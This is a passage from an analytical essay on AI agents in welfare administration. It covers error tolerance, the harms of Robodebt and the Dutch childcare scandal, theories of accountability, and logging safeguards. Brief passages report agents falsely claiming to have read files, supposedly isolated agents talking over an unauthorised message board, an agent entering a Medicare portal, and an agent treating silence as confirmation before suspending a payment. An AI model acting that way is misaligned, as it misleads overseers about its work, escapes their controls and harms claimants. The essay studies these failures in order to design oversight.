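Taxpayers have a good claim to be heard. They fund the support, lose money when the office pays the wrong people, and elect the politicians who are responsible for it. Many of them will also need help one day. They care about more than cost, too. When Nettle, Chrisp and colleagues had 800 UK adults choose between welfare schemes in *What Do People Want From a Welfare System?*, the effect on poverty influenced their choices most. But a public average gives everyone's opinion equal weight, however much each person has at stake. If a fifth of the population are claimants and the two groups differ by 5.9 points, the average is 1.2 points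 from the non-claimants' opinion and 4.7 from the claimants'. The argument that taxpayers may need help later also assumes that they can imagine being claimants, and Dong's non-claimants mostly couldn't.

Letting claimants decide which errors are acceptable would give the decision to the people the errors hurt. It would also protect minorities whose losses barely affect the result of a national poll. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a city's system for detecting welfare fraud that disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents. Those flagged often had no effective way to contest the suspicion, and the city suspended the system in response to criticism. Participants in Nesta's workshops on social care also wanted people who receive care to help assess AI tools.

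But claimants don't pay the full cost of the safeguards they might ask for, such as a second official to check each file. They also disagree with each other, and a survey of current claimants leaves out people the office has wrongly turned away. Asking claimants might not produce a stricter limit on errors either, because in the third experiment they put slightly less weight on errors than non-claimants did. In child protection, the people affected can want opposite things, and the child is usually too young to answer a survey.

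A third view is that neither group's tolerance should count where someone has a legal right. If the law entitles the office cleaner to rent support, her neighbours can't vote it away, and other claimants can't give it up on her behalf in return for a faster service. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) applies a similar idea to a hypothetical welfare system. In that system, applicants must be able to understand the main reasons for a refusal and correct errors with evidence, without carrying too much of the burden. The system must also limit the damage that an error does to their livelihood.

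The problem with this view is that every system refuses some people who are entitled to help, even one run entirely by careful officials. Delay also keeps people from money they are entitled to, so an office can't respect the right simply by waiting until it is certain. Somebody has to choose how much to spend on avoiding errors and how much delay to accept. The right determines what the office owes the cleaner once it has wrongly refused her, but it doesn't determine what error rate is acceptable.

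The answer may depend on the trade-off. When an office accepts more false denials to reduce false awards, claimants bear the first kind of error and taxpayers the second, so both should have a say. When it accepts more false denials to speed up decisions, claimants bear the errors and get most of the benefit, while taxpayers gain only if the faster service is also cheaper. On that trade-off, claimants' preferences should count most, and a national average is a poor substitute for them. Some offices could let each applicant choose between a quick decision by an agent and a slower one by an official. That would respect the wide differences among claimants, as long as the office kept enough officials to make the slower option realistic.

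## What harm does a wrong decision do when nobody is physically injured?

A survey about error tolerance counts every wrongly refused claimant as one error, whether she waits a week for her money or loses her flat. Most of the harm to such people is non-physical, meaning a loss of money, time, dignity, privacy, fair treatment or mental wellbeing, without bodily injury. Automated public systems have already caused a great deal of such harm. The best-documented cases are Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands. Two smaller cases, in Arkansas and Idaho, involved home care for disabled people.

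None of these systems was an AI agent. Robodebt applied a fixed rule, Arkansas and Idaho used formulas, and the Dutch tax office combined a risk-scoring algorithm with harsh decisions by its own staff. The cases are good evidence of what wrong decisions do to people, but not of how often AI agents would make them.

### Robodebt

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. Beach (2026), the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, explains that from July 2015 to November 2019 the Robodebt program spread the tax figure evenly over the period it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a cleaner earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record shows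 A$13,000, or A$500 a fortnight when spread over the year, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits. If a person couldn't explain the discrepancy, the government recorded a debt and could take the money from their later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

In this way the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,100 each, and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A proper recalculation later showed that some of them did owe at least as much as the government had collected from them, but averaging couldn't distinguish these people from those who owed nothing.

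The fault was public knowledge. A tribunal repeatedly rejected debts calculated by averaging income, and public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The government continued the scheme until November 2019, when victims began a class action. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later uncovered thousands of documents about what officials had known.

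The government returned the money it had collected and paid victims A$112 million under a first settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is compensation. Most people who had repaid a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving anything, or submit evidence of their losses and receive up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The last payments should arrive by July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion, but according to The New Daily (2026), Robodebt has cost more than A$2.4 billion.

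Few individuals have faced consequences. Australia's anti-corruption commission investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). One had intentionally misled another department in 2015, while the proposal was on its way to Cabinet, and the other had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither to prosecutors, because it didn't have enough admissible evidence.

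### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit toward childcare. If a nursery's yearly statement was missing or didn't match a parent's application, the office wrote to ask for evidence. It sent about 193,000 of these letters a year between 2007 and 2018, according to Palmen (2026), the state secretary in charge of compensating the victims.

Officials could reasonably ask parents for evidence, but they often acted unreasonably afterwards. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists five criteria for recognising victims of biased treatment: officials stopped benefits without assessing the individual case, demanded far too many documents, failed to ask for a missing document, refused the benefit over the slightest irregularity, or carried out a "zero tolerance" investigation. Some parents had to repay tens of thousands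 of euros.

The tax office also used a self-learning algorithm to create risk profiles of applicants, which led to unlawful ethnic profiling of people with dual nationality, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2022). Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a self-learning system wrongly accused about 35,000 families. Their account probably blames the algorithm too much, since officials could do everything on the ministry's list without an algorithm.

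Parents' lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. Rutte remained prime minister after the next election. The privacy regulator imposed two fines on the tax office, which only moved money from one part of the state to another. One was €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, and the other was €3.7 million for keeping a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, many of them wrongly listed (AP, 2022).

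About 69,000 people applied for compensation. The Dutch government recognised just over 43,000 of them as victims and gave each at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Parents who lost more, such as a home or a job, can claim extra. About 19,000 had done so by March 2026, but only 3,300 had received any extra money, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The committee that assessed each family's actual loss had 9,000 parents waiting and would have needed another 15 years to reach them all. The government has asked them to switch to quicker schemes that pay standard amounts.

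Some of the compensation may have gone to the wrong people. The newspaper NRC found that at least 20,000 parents had received money they weren't entitled to, which delayed help for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). For years the compensation office believed it had no complete record of the tax office's letters, so it accepted parents' word that none had come. Palmen rejects the figure and argues that nobody could check it without reassessing every parent. But by Palmen's own account, 87% of parents answered the letters, and the office is unlikely to have lost replies on a large scale. Some wrong awards therefore seem very likely, even if there were fewer than 20,000.

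### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas and Idaho used formulas to decide how much help disabled people got at home. An assessor interviewed each person, and a computer turned the answers into weekly hours of care in Arkansas and a yearly budget in Idaho. Idaho's formula applied to about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, people with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia and multiple sclerosis lost 20–50% of their care overnight. Tammy Dobbs, whose story Longoni and colleagues used in an experiment, was one of them.

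Patients could not check the calculation until they sued. In Arkansas, the lawsuits revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and overlooked some problems caused by diabetes. A federal judge ruled against Idaho's system in 2016, and a state judge struck down Arkansas's in 2018, about two years after the cuts began. Neither state set up a compensation scheme on the Australian or Dutch scale. A court can restore someone's hours of care from the date of its ruling, but that person has still missed baths and meals in the meantime.

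### What would carry over to agents

An agent that manages benefits could repeat much of the harm Robodebt did. It too would compare records from different agencies and act on any mismatch, and claimants who had done nothing wrong would then have to prove it. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call this reversing the burden of proof, and point out that it is hardest on people with little time, money or command of the language. Automatic collection makes things worse, because a claimant can lose the money before she has found her payslips. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency generally stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, and a benefits office could give its agent the same rule.

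An agent might do better in some ways. The Robodebt program could only divide one number by another, whereas an agent could write to the cleaner's employer and ask what she earned each fortnight.

Finding the victims of an agent's errors afterwards could be harder, though. Robodebt's averaged debts all came from one rule, so the government can now use its own data to sort claimants by how it calculated their debts. An agent's steps can differ from case to case, so without a full log of them, an office might be unable to tell which decisions were wrong. It would then face the same choice as the Dutch compensation office between believing everyone and making victims prove their case.

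### What people lost

The table lists the main kinds of harm in these cases and whether an office could find them in its own records.

| Harm | Example | Would the office's records show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | Money taken from benefits and tax refunds | Yes |
| Debt | Loans to pay the government | Only debts to the state |
| Time | Searching for old payslips | No |
| Distress | Psychological problems in parents and children | Rarely |
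| Stigma | Feeling like a criminal | No |
| Discrimination | Extra checks on dual nationals | Only if someone compares groups |
| Not claiming | Eligible people who stay away | No |

Debt can grow well beyond the original mistake. Robodebt's victims took out loans, sold their cars and spent their savings, according to BBC's *Robodebt*. In the Netherlands, Blik op Nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that a court in The Hague described a "snowball effect" in one mother's case. The tax office reclaimed her childcare benefit for eight different years and deducted the debts from her other benefits, including her rent support. It reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000, some of it rightly, and in 2017 it began seizing part of her wages. She says she lost her home twice, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen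 van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. She also says her debts used up all of the €197,092 she received in compensation. In November 2026 the court ruled that the state must compensate her three children too, though it called the case exceptional.

Contesting a decision takes time, especially when it concerns events from years ago. Robodebt covered income as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who received a notice in 2017 might have had to find payslips from six years earlier, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed. People who responded in time and never had a debt calculated by averaging their income get nothing from the 2026 settlement, although responding also took them time and caused them worry.

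Wrong decisions can cause psychological harm that is hard to prove. The Dutch tax office wrongly labelled a couple from Nijverdal as fraudsters and demanded tens of thousands of euros. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reports that an independent examination found the affair caused psychological harm to both parents and their children. Their lawyer says this is the first time anyone has established such a link in a civil case, more than five years after the cabinet resigned over the affair. The poorest victims may find it hardest to get such evidence. One person who objected to Australia's Robodebt settlement said many victims couldn't afford medical help at the time, so they have little evidence to submit now.

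A wrong decision can stigmatise people whether or not they end up paying. The royal commission concluded that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In the Netherlands, the tax office kept some people on a blacklist of suspects. An anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on it, and there was no way off, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*.

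Discrimination can also harm people whose cases end correctly. *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (NL Times, 2020) reports that the Dutch tax office still held records of dual nationality for 1.4 million people in May 2018, although it should have deleted them in 2014. If the office checked a parent because of her second nationality and she then received the right amount, her case would count as correct in any error rate, even though she had gone through a check that her neighbours avoided.

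People who stop claiming benefits are the hardest to count. Experiments by Longoni and colleagues suggest that some people may not apply for a benefit if an algorithm is involved. If victims of Robodebt later avoided claiming benefits they were entitled to, the government would have recorded this as lower spending.

### When the harm became physical

The decisions in Arkansas and Idaho were about money and hours of care, but the people affected needed that care to eat, wash and get out of bed. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report that some suffered preventable medical complications. An office might reasonably classify a care budget as administrative, like a parking permit, and miss this risk.

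Robodebt's link to suicide is well established, but the number of deaths is uncertain. The royal commission heard from families who believed the scheme had played a part in two deaths, and it was confident there had been others. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. The 2026 settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. The widely repeated claim that the scheme caused more than 2,000 deaths is false, according to RMIT's *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*. The figure counts people who died from any cause after receiving a notice, and many people in such a large group of recipients would have died anyway.

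Some Dutch families lost their children for a time. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report that more than 2,000 children were taken into state care, but this figure doesn't show how many would have stayed at home if the tax office had treated their parents properly, because families in debt often have other problems too. A review of the files might have shown this for some families, but the government has postponed the review it promised, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

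### Why diffuse harm is easy to miss

Diffuse harm is harm spread over many people or causes, so that each loss is small or hard to trace. It lasts partly because few people will spend a day disputing a $40 loss, and few lawyers will take the case. Small losses are also unlikely to be compensated, because administering the payments can cost more than the losses themselves. Administering the 2026 Robodebt settlement may cost up to A$60 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, or nearly A$500 each.

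Even a very severe harm can seem like an isolated misfortune if each official sees only one case and nobody looks for a common cause. According to AAP, the royal commission found that departments sometimes reviewed individual cases after Robodebt recipients killed themselves, but these reviews never led to a serious examination of the scheme. The tribunal likewise rejected averaged debts one at a time while the program kept producing more.

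Delay also makes it harder to see that a wrong decision caused the harm. A family may lose its home several years after the decision, after falling into debt with several creditors.

Many victims never find out about the error. Even people with payslips and unions can be underpaid for years. National Australia Bank underpaid 65,999 current and former employees between 2012 and 2026 because of payroll mistakes, according to Sözcü's *14 yıl boyunca maaşları eksik yatıran dev banka 66 bin çalışanına rekor*. The bank reported the problem itself in late 2019, seven years after it began. Individual repayments range from A$5 to A$87,000, and money for former employees the bank can't find will go into a government account for unclaimed funds. A benefits claimant is even less likely to notice that an agent has used the wrong earnings figure, because benefit formulas are complicated and her payment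 may change every month anyway.

### Adding up harm

Suppose an agent makes two errors in one year. It wrongly deducts $40 from each of 50,000 people, and each spends three hours on the phone about it. It also wrongly stops rent support for 20 people, who all lose their homes. Each of the 20 loses $60,000 in moving costs, higher rent and belongings, and spends 200 hours dealing with it. If an hour is worth $15, the totals are as follows.

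| | Wrong deduction | Stopped rent support |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 50,000 | 20 |
| Money lost | $2,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Hours lost | 150,000 | 4,000 |
| Total, with time at $15 an hour | $4,250,000 | $1,260,000 |
| Homes lost | 0 | 20 |

Measured by total loss, the wrong deduction is more than three times as bad. But the total doesn't show how the loss is distributed. If 50 people had each lost $85,000, the total would also be $4.25 million, but hardly anyone would consider that equivalent to 50,000 people each losing $40 and part of a day. The total also leaves out harms that aren't priced here, such as the distress of an eviction or a child's change of school. Treating the two errors as equally bad would mean that losing a home is only as bad as 2,500 of the small losses, and most people would probably say it is worse.

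Counting only severe cases reverses the ranking, 20 against none, and ignores the harm from the wrong deduction, even though the 150,000 hours alone equal about 75 years of full-time work. The count of zero may also be too low. Some of the 50,000 people had no money to spare, and losing $40 could have made them miss a rent payment and start falling behind. If just one in every 2,500 people affected eventually lost their home as a result, the wrong deduction would also have led to 20 people losing their homes. The office would probably never connect those evictions with a $40 mistake.

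An office couldn't follow a general rule that no number of $40 losses can outweigh the loss of a home, although some people would say this and it is easy to accept in this example. The office would have to ignore every small error for as long as it could spend anything more on preventing one eviction.

An office would inform the public better by publishing how many people fall into each band of financial loss, how many lost a home, a job or essential care, and how many have got their money back. These figures would also show what kind of correction is needed. An office can refund $40 each to 50,000 people in one batch without asking them to apply, but if 20 tenants face eviction, an official has to reach them before it happens.

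## Who is accountable when an agent gets it wrong?

An office can publish how many people lost money or a home through its agent's errors without anyone having to answer for those errors. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as a benefits agency, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If it couldn't face any, it would only be handing over information. The consequences needn't be formal. Ombudsmen in many countries can't punish anyone, but they can still be very effective at putting things right for people.

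By this definition, accountability means justifying what has already happened, so consulting claimants before launch doesn't count. Publishing an agent's logs doesn't count either, although a forum may need them. The accountable actor has to be a person or an organisation, and it is often hard to say which. An agent can produce a fluent explanation for suspending a payment, but a forum can't fine, sack or embarrass it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) object to the common phrase "accountable algorithms" because it shifts responsibility from the people who develop, own and operate a system to the technology.

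### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that it is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for a government decision because so many contribute to it. He called this the problem of many hands. Rules and habits also outlast the people who introduced them, so an organisation's conduct often results from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

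Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and added three other barriers to accountability: developers treat errors as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. Her update with Cooper and others explains how machine learning makes accountability harder. Developers now build on models that other companies trained, and each of those models is already the work of many hands.

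The "bug" excuse also becomes more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can dismiss each misdiagnosis as part of the expected 6%, and if accuracy later drops, they can call the drop a bug. A benefits agency that announced that 2% of suspensions would be wrong could likewise dismiss each wrongful suspension as expected, but publishing the rate does not settle who is accountable for those errors.

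Thompson (2017) replies in *Designing Responsibility* that a forum can hold individuals responsible far more often than people assume. He asks whether someone's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Several common excuses then fail. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" can't excuse one official without excusing all of them. Ignorance is no excuse for an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular mistake. Officials who say they had no choice usually had options they disliked.

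Thompson concedes that the harm can still exceed what individuals could fairly answer for, even when their contributions are added together. The remedy is to appoint named overseers who must monitor how the organisation works and fix faults in its design, or recommend fixes. If they neglect this, it will be clear who is to blame for the next failure. The overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, but these requirements conflict because the best information tends to come from friends on the inside.

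### The responsibility gap

The second diagnosis is more radical because it implies that perhaps nobody is responsible. The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Normally, if a machine works as its manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for what it does, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Matthias bases this division on control. The operator can learn from the manual what to expect, and so can decide how to use the machine.

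A machine that learns while it is running breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, causing an expensive missed meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since installation. Software agents add to the problem because they act out of their creator's sight, so the creator may not learn of a fault until much later. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for actions they couldn't control, and that giving up such machines isn't realistic.

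A benefits agent can differ from the elevator, because an agency can keep using one version of the model and test it before launch. But the agent still chooses its own steps, so reading its instructions won't show what it will do with a particular file.

The main reply is that an institution chose to deploy the system. The agency can't predict which claimants its agent will wrongly suspend, but a pilot can show roughly how many. If 2% of suspensions in the pilot were wrong and the agency lets the agent make 10,000 suspensions a year, it has accepted that about 200 people a year will wrongly lose their money. Matthias rejects this kind of answer in a footnote because a statistic can't rule out a particular error. That is true, but under Thompson's test the agency is responsible if it should have known such errors were likely.

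Other philosophers also deny that there is a responsibility gap, or that it matters much. Tigard (2020) takes the first position in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI doesn't necessarily create a gap, and that a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. Kiener (2025) thinks AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little, and that the difficulty is dealing with the abundance.

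*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because delegating a tragic choice to a machine can spare people some of the psychological burden of making it. This has some appeal for an official who must decide which of two families gets the last emergency flat. But the family that loses still needs somebody to explain the decision, and the agency can do that even if no official deserves blame.

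The argument that whoever deploys an agent is accountable for it works less well when several agents interact. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that people often treat an agent's owner as responsible, while the agents don't reliably behave as if they answer to that owner. When agents trigger each other's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. If a claimant's AI assistant sends the wrong income to a benefits agency's agent, which then suspends her payment, both the claimant and the agency chose to deploy an agent. The agency should still have to explain the suspension, because only it could stop the payment.

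### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame often falls on a human operator who had little control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because, while a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the operator protects the system by absorbing the blame.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and chosen not to shut down the reactor. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times*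 headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

An operator can be at fault. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident and made it worse. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver's job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, and a person can do that job badly. A fair judgement depends on what the person could see, how long they had to react, and whether they had the authority to intervene.

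The public may hold more than just the operator responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites empirical work by Noh in which laypeople divided responsibility among the humans and AI systems involved. This suggests that many citizens wouldn't be satisfied with an agency that blamed only its software or only a caseworker. Noh's work doesn't show how they would divide the blame for a wrongly stopped benefit, and people who have read only a headline may divide it differently.

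Longoni and colleagues' experiments are less comforting. Once participants read that a human would make the final decision, an algorithm's failure did not make them expect further failures any more than a person's failure did. The experiments did not measure whom participants blamed, but they suggest that an agency can protect an agent's reputation by putting an official's name on its decisions, even if the official has no real chance of catching its mistakes.

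### One suspended payment, five parties

Suppose the office cleaner's hours fall in March and she reports the change. In May, an agent checks her claim against a tax database that is updated once a quarter and still shows her old earnings. The agent writes to her employer, gets no reply within five days, treats the silence as confirmation and suspends her rent support. The next morning, the suspension is one of 400 entries on an official's list, and the cleaner finds out about it when her rent payment fails.

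A technology company provided the model, and a contractor built the service for the agency. The table lists what each party could have done.

| | Could have known | Could have prevented | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | That the model sometimes treats missing evidence as confirmation | Some errors of this kind, by improving the model or warning customers | What it told customers about the model's faults |
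| Contractor | That the tax data could be months old | This error, by making the agent hand over the case when nobody replied | The design and testing of the service |
| Agency | How often the agent wrongly suspended people in the pilot | This error, by continuing payments until an official had checked | The suspension, and the decision to let the agent make it |
| Supervising official | What the list showed | Perhaps this error, if the list showed the date of the tax data | Ignoring a visible warning |
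| Claimant | Her real hours | Nothing, because nobody contacted her first | The truth of what she declared |

The provider knows more about the model than anyone else involved, but it knows nothing about the cleaner. Cooper and colleagues point out that companies design such models for general use and their customers apply them to particular tasks. If the provider never made clear what the model was suitable for, it could share the blame. If it had warned customers not to let the model stop people's income without a check, most of the blame would move to the contractor and the agency.

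The contractor was most directly involved in the mistake because it decided what the agent should do when an employer didn't reply. It might say that the agency approved the rule. The agency might say that the official could have reversed the suspension, and the official might say that the agent had already imposed it. Thompson's tests are useful because all of these statements can be true without excusing anyone.

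The official is in the weakest position. Checking 400 suspensions in a seven-hour day leaves 63 seconds for each, with no breaks. If the list didn't show how old the earnings figure was, reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped. An official who saw a warning and ignored it should answer for that, but whoever set the workload should be accountable for how little time each check was given.

The agency could have done the most to prevent the harm. It decided that suspensions would take effect before anyone reviewed them, and it could have changed this without changing the model. The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected support this focus on the agency, because what people could see, stop or undo depended heavily on how the agent was deployed. Some incidents involving highly autonomous agents harmed people who, like the cleaner, had never used the agent.

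The sixth party is the tax authority, whose figure was out of date. It may have met its own deadline for updating the database. The agency should have known that a quarterly figure can't show what someone earned last week.

The cleaner has little to answer for, but she belongs in the forum. Cooper and colleagues argue that a person harmed by someone's blameworthy action almost always has the right to demand an explanation. In practice she can probably demand one only from the agency, because she has no contract with the contractor or the provider and may not know that either exists.

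### Four ways to assign responsibility

One proposal is to name a responsible official for every agent. In a commentary for South Africa's Mail & Guardian, the behavioral scientist Gleb Tsipursky argues that identifiable officials should remain accountable for every consequential action. This gives a parliament or a journalist someone to question. The agency should name the executive who approved the agent and can switch it off, a role close to that of Thompson's overseers. Naming the person who reads the list of 400 suspensions instead would create a moral crumple zone.

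Another option is to hold the agency responsible whether or not anyone in it was at fault. Bovens calls this general approach corporate accountability, and notes that courts often prefer it because they don't need to work out which official did what. Similarly, the United Arab Emirates makes the institution that deploys an agent responsible for any harm to citizens. This arrangement is best for the cleaner because she doesn't have to investigate three organisations to get an answer.

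*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) objects that making an organisation liable for its agent's behavior doesn't establish who is responsible for an individual decision. This should matter to future claimants, because an agency that never finds out why errors happen will probably repeat them. Penalties are also a weak deterrent when an agency pays them with public money, as the Dutch tax office did. According to Thompson, holding only the organisation responsible treats all its members alike, regardless of how much each contributed.

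The agency, contractor and provider can also divide their duties by contract. The contractor might promise to test how the agent handles missing replies, and the provider to report faults it discovers. This puts each duty on the party best able to carry it out. But contracts can also protect suppliers, as Nissenbaum warned about software licences. A contract is a sensible way to decide who reimburses the agency after it has put things right. It shouldn't determine whether the cleaner gets an explanation. (What she can claim in law is a separate matter.)

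The last proposal is to limit what the agent may do. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes an "oversight fallacy" in which officials review an AI system's results although the important judgements came earlier, when somebody chose its objectives and data. Santoro imagines a city whose AI system coordinates traffic, energy, policing and budgets. No single decision is clearly wrong, but investment gradually shifts toward neighborhoods that are already doing well, and an official who approved each decision separately might never notice the shift.

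Santoro proposes that governments set limits when they delegate authority, including what a system may optimise, which data it may use and when a human must take over. They should also distinguish administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide how to weigh fairness against efficiency. For the benefits agent, a five-day deadline that ignores postal delays is an administrative error. Deciding how many false denials to accept to prevent a false award is a political choice that a minister should defend in parliament, rather than one for an engineer at the contractor to make.

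An agency can combine all four. It would set the limits before launch and name the executive accountable for them. After an error, it would answer to the claimant before arguing with its suppliers, because the cleaner's rent is due long before anyone settles a contract dispute.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) want a much stricter limit. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, divides AI systems into five levels by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, people decide which tools exist, while the system decides which to use, when and how. At the fifth, a "fully autonomous" agent can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set.

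Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to safety, privacy and security increase each time people hand more control to an agent, because errors build up over steps and the agent can act outside the safeguards its developers planned. They describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify these risks, and recommend semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control.

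Supporters of full autonomy say it could help researchers understand human intelligence, or compensate for human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence, which many companies are trying to build, to be fully autonomous by nature. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system.

Human error deserves more weight in public services than Mitchell and colleagues give it. If officials wrongly refuse more people than an agent would, keeping the officials in control also does harm. The strength of this objection depends on the task, and Mitchell and colleagues compare lists of benefits and risks rather than measured error rates.

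A bigger problem for public offices is that the proposed ban would not cover most of the agents that worry claimants. The agent that suspended the cleaner's rent support acted alone, but it used only the tools its contractor gave it, so it belongs on the fourth level and Mitchell and colleagues would call it semi-autonomous. An agent that writes its own code to tidy a spreadsheet might reach the fifth level if nobody confined it, yet do far less damage.

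Reducing autonomy doesn't prevent every kind of failure either. Wang and colleagues found all 12 of their failure types at both low and high autonomy, including some failures that an approval step would have missed. The missile example supports the narrower rule of checking before any action that can't be undone. An office that notices its mistake can restore a suspended payment within days, but it can't easily reverse an eviction.

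### Records that make an answer possible

A forum can judge what happened only if somebody has kept a record of it. McMullen recommends three safeguards in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*. McMullen runs a company that builds security systems for agents and so has a commercial interest in the advice, but it fits the cleaner's case well.

Each agent should have its own identity, tied to an accountable person or institution. If the benefits agent used an official's login, the record would show that the official had suspended the payment. That would be unfair to the official and would hide the agent's errors among everyone else's.

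The agency should also record what it has allowed the agent to do. McMullen suggests a mandate stating who authorised which agent to do which task, within what limits and until what date. Computers should enforce the mandate each time the agent acts, and the agency should be able to withdraw it everywhere at once. Tsipursky proposes a similar "authority budget" and adds that the limits must be outside the agent's control, citing an OpenAI security test in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. Giving an agent an account that cannot suspend payments is a much stronger safeguard than instructing the agent not to suspend them.

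Finally, the agency needs a log that neither the agent nor its supplier controls. According to McMullen, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, but the responsible agency, Services Australia, learned of it only in September, from OpenAI itself. Without its own records, an agency in that position has to rely on the supplier's account of what the agent did. McMullen therefore recommends signing each log entry so that an auditor can check it independently. Tsipursky adds that no contract should stop auditors or courts from reconstructing what an agent did.

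For the cleaner's suspension, a useful log would record the versions of the model and its instructions, the tax figure and its date, the letter to her employer, the permission under which the agent acted, and when the official opened the case. A tribunal could then see that the earnings figure was out of date and that the agent had treated silence as confirmation. It could ask the contractor to identify who wrote that rule and the agency to identify who approved it. Without the log, the tribunal would have only the parties' competing accounts.

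The log should record what the agent did, not just the agent's explanation. Smyth and colleagues found that agents sometimes claim to have read files they never opened, so the databases and payment systems should keep their own records of each request. Signing a log entry can prove that nobody altered a tax figure after the agent read it, but the figure may already have been wrong.

Detailed logs also create a new store of private information about claimants' earnings, debts and families. McMullen proposes letting systems confirm a single fact, such as a claimant's eligibility, without copying the whole file. This would reduce the privacy risk in routine checks, but a tribunal investigating an error may need the underlying figures, so the agency would still have to keep them and control who can see them.

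Claimants need a practical way to use these records. Tsipursky points out that some people have no smartphone or reliable internet, and says nobody should have to challenge an error through the broken portal that caused it. The cleaner should be able to walk into an office, ask a person to review her case, and get an explanation she can understand without reading the log.

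## What can a person harmed by an agent's error claim in law?

Someone whose benefit an agent has wrongly stopped can seek two kinds of legal remedy. An appeal or a court can correct the decision and restore the money the office owed her. Compensation covers other harm the mistake caused, such as bank charges or distress, and is much harder to get.

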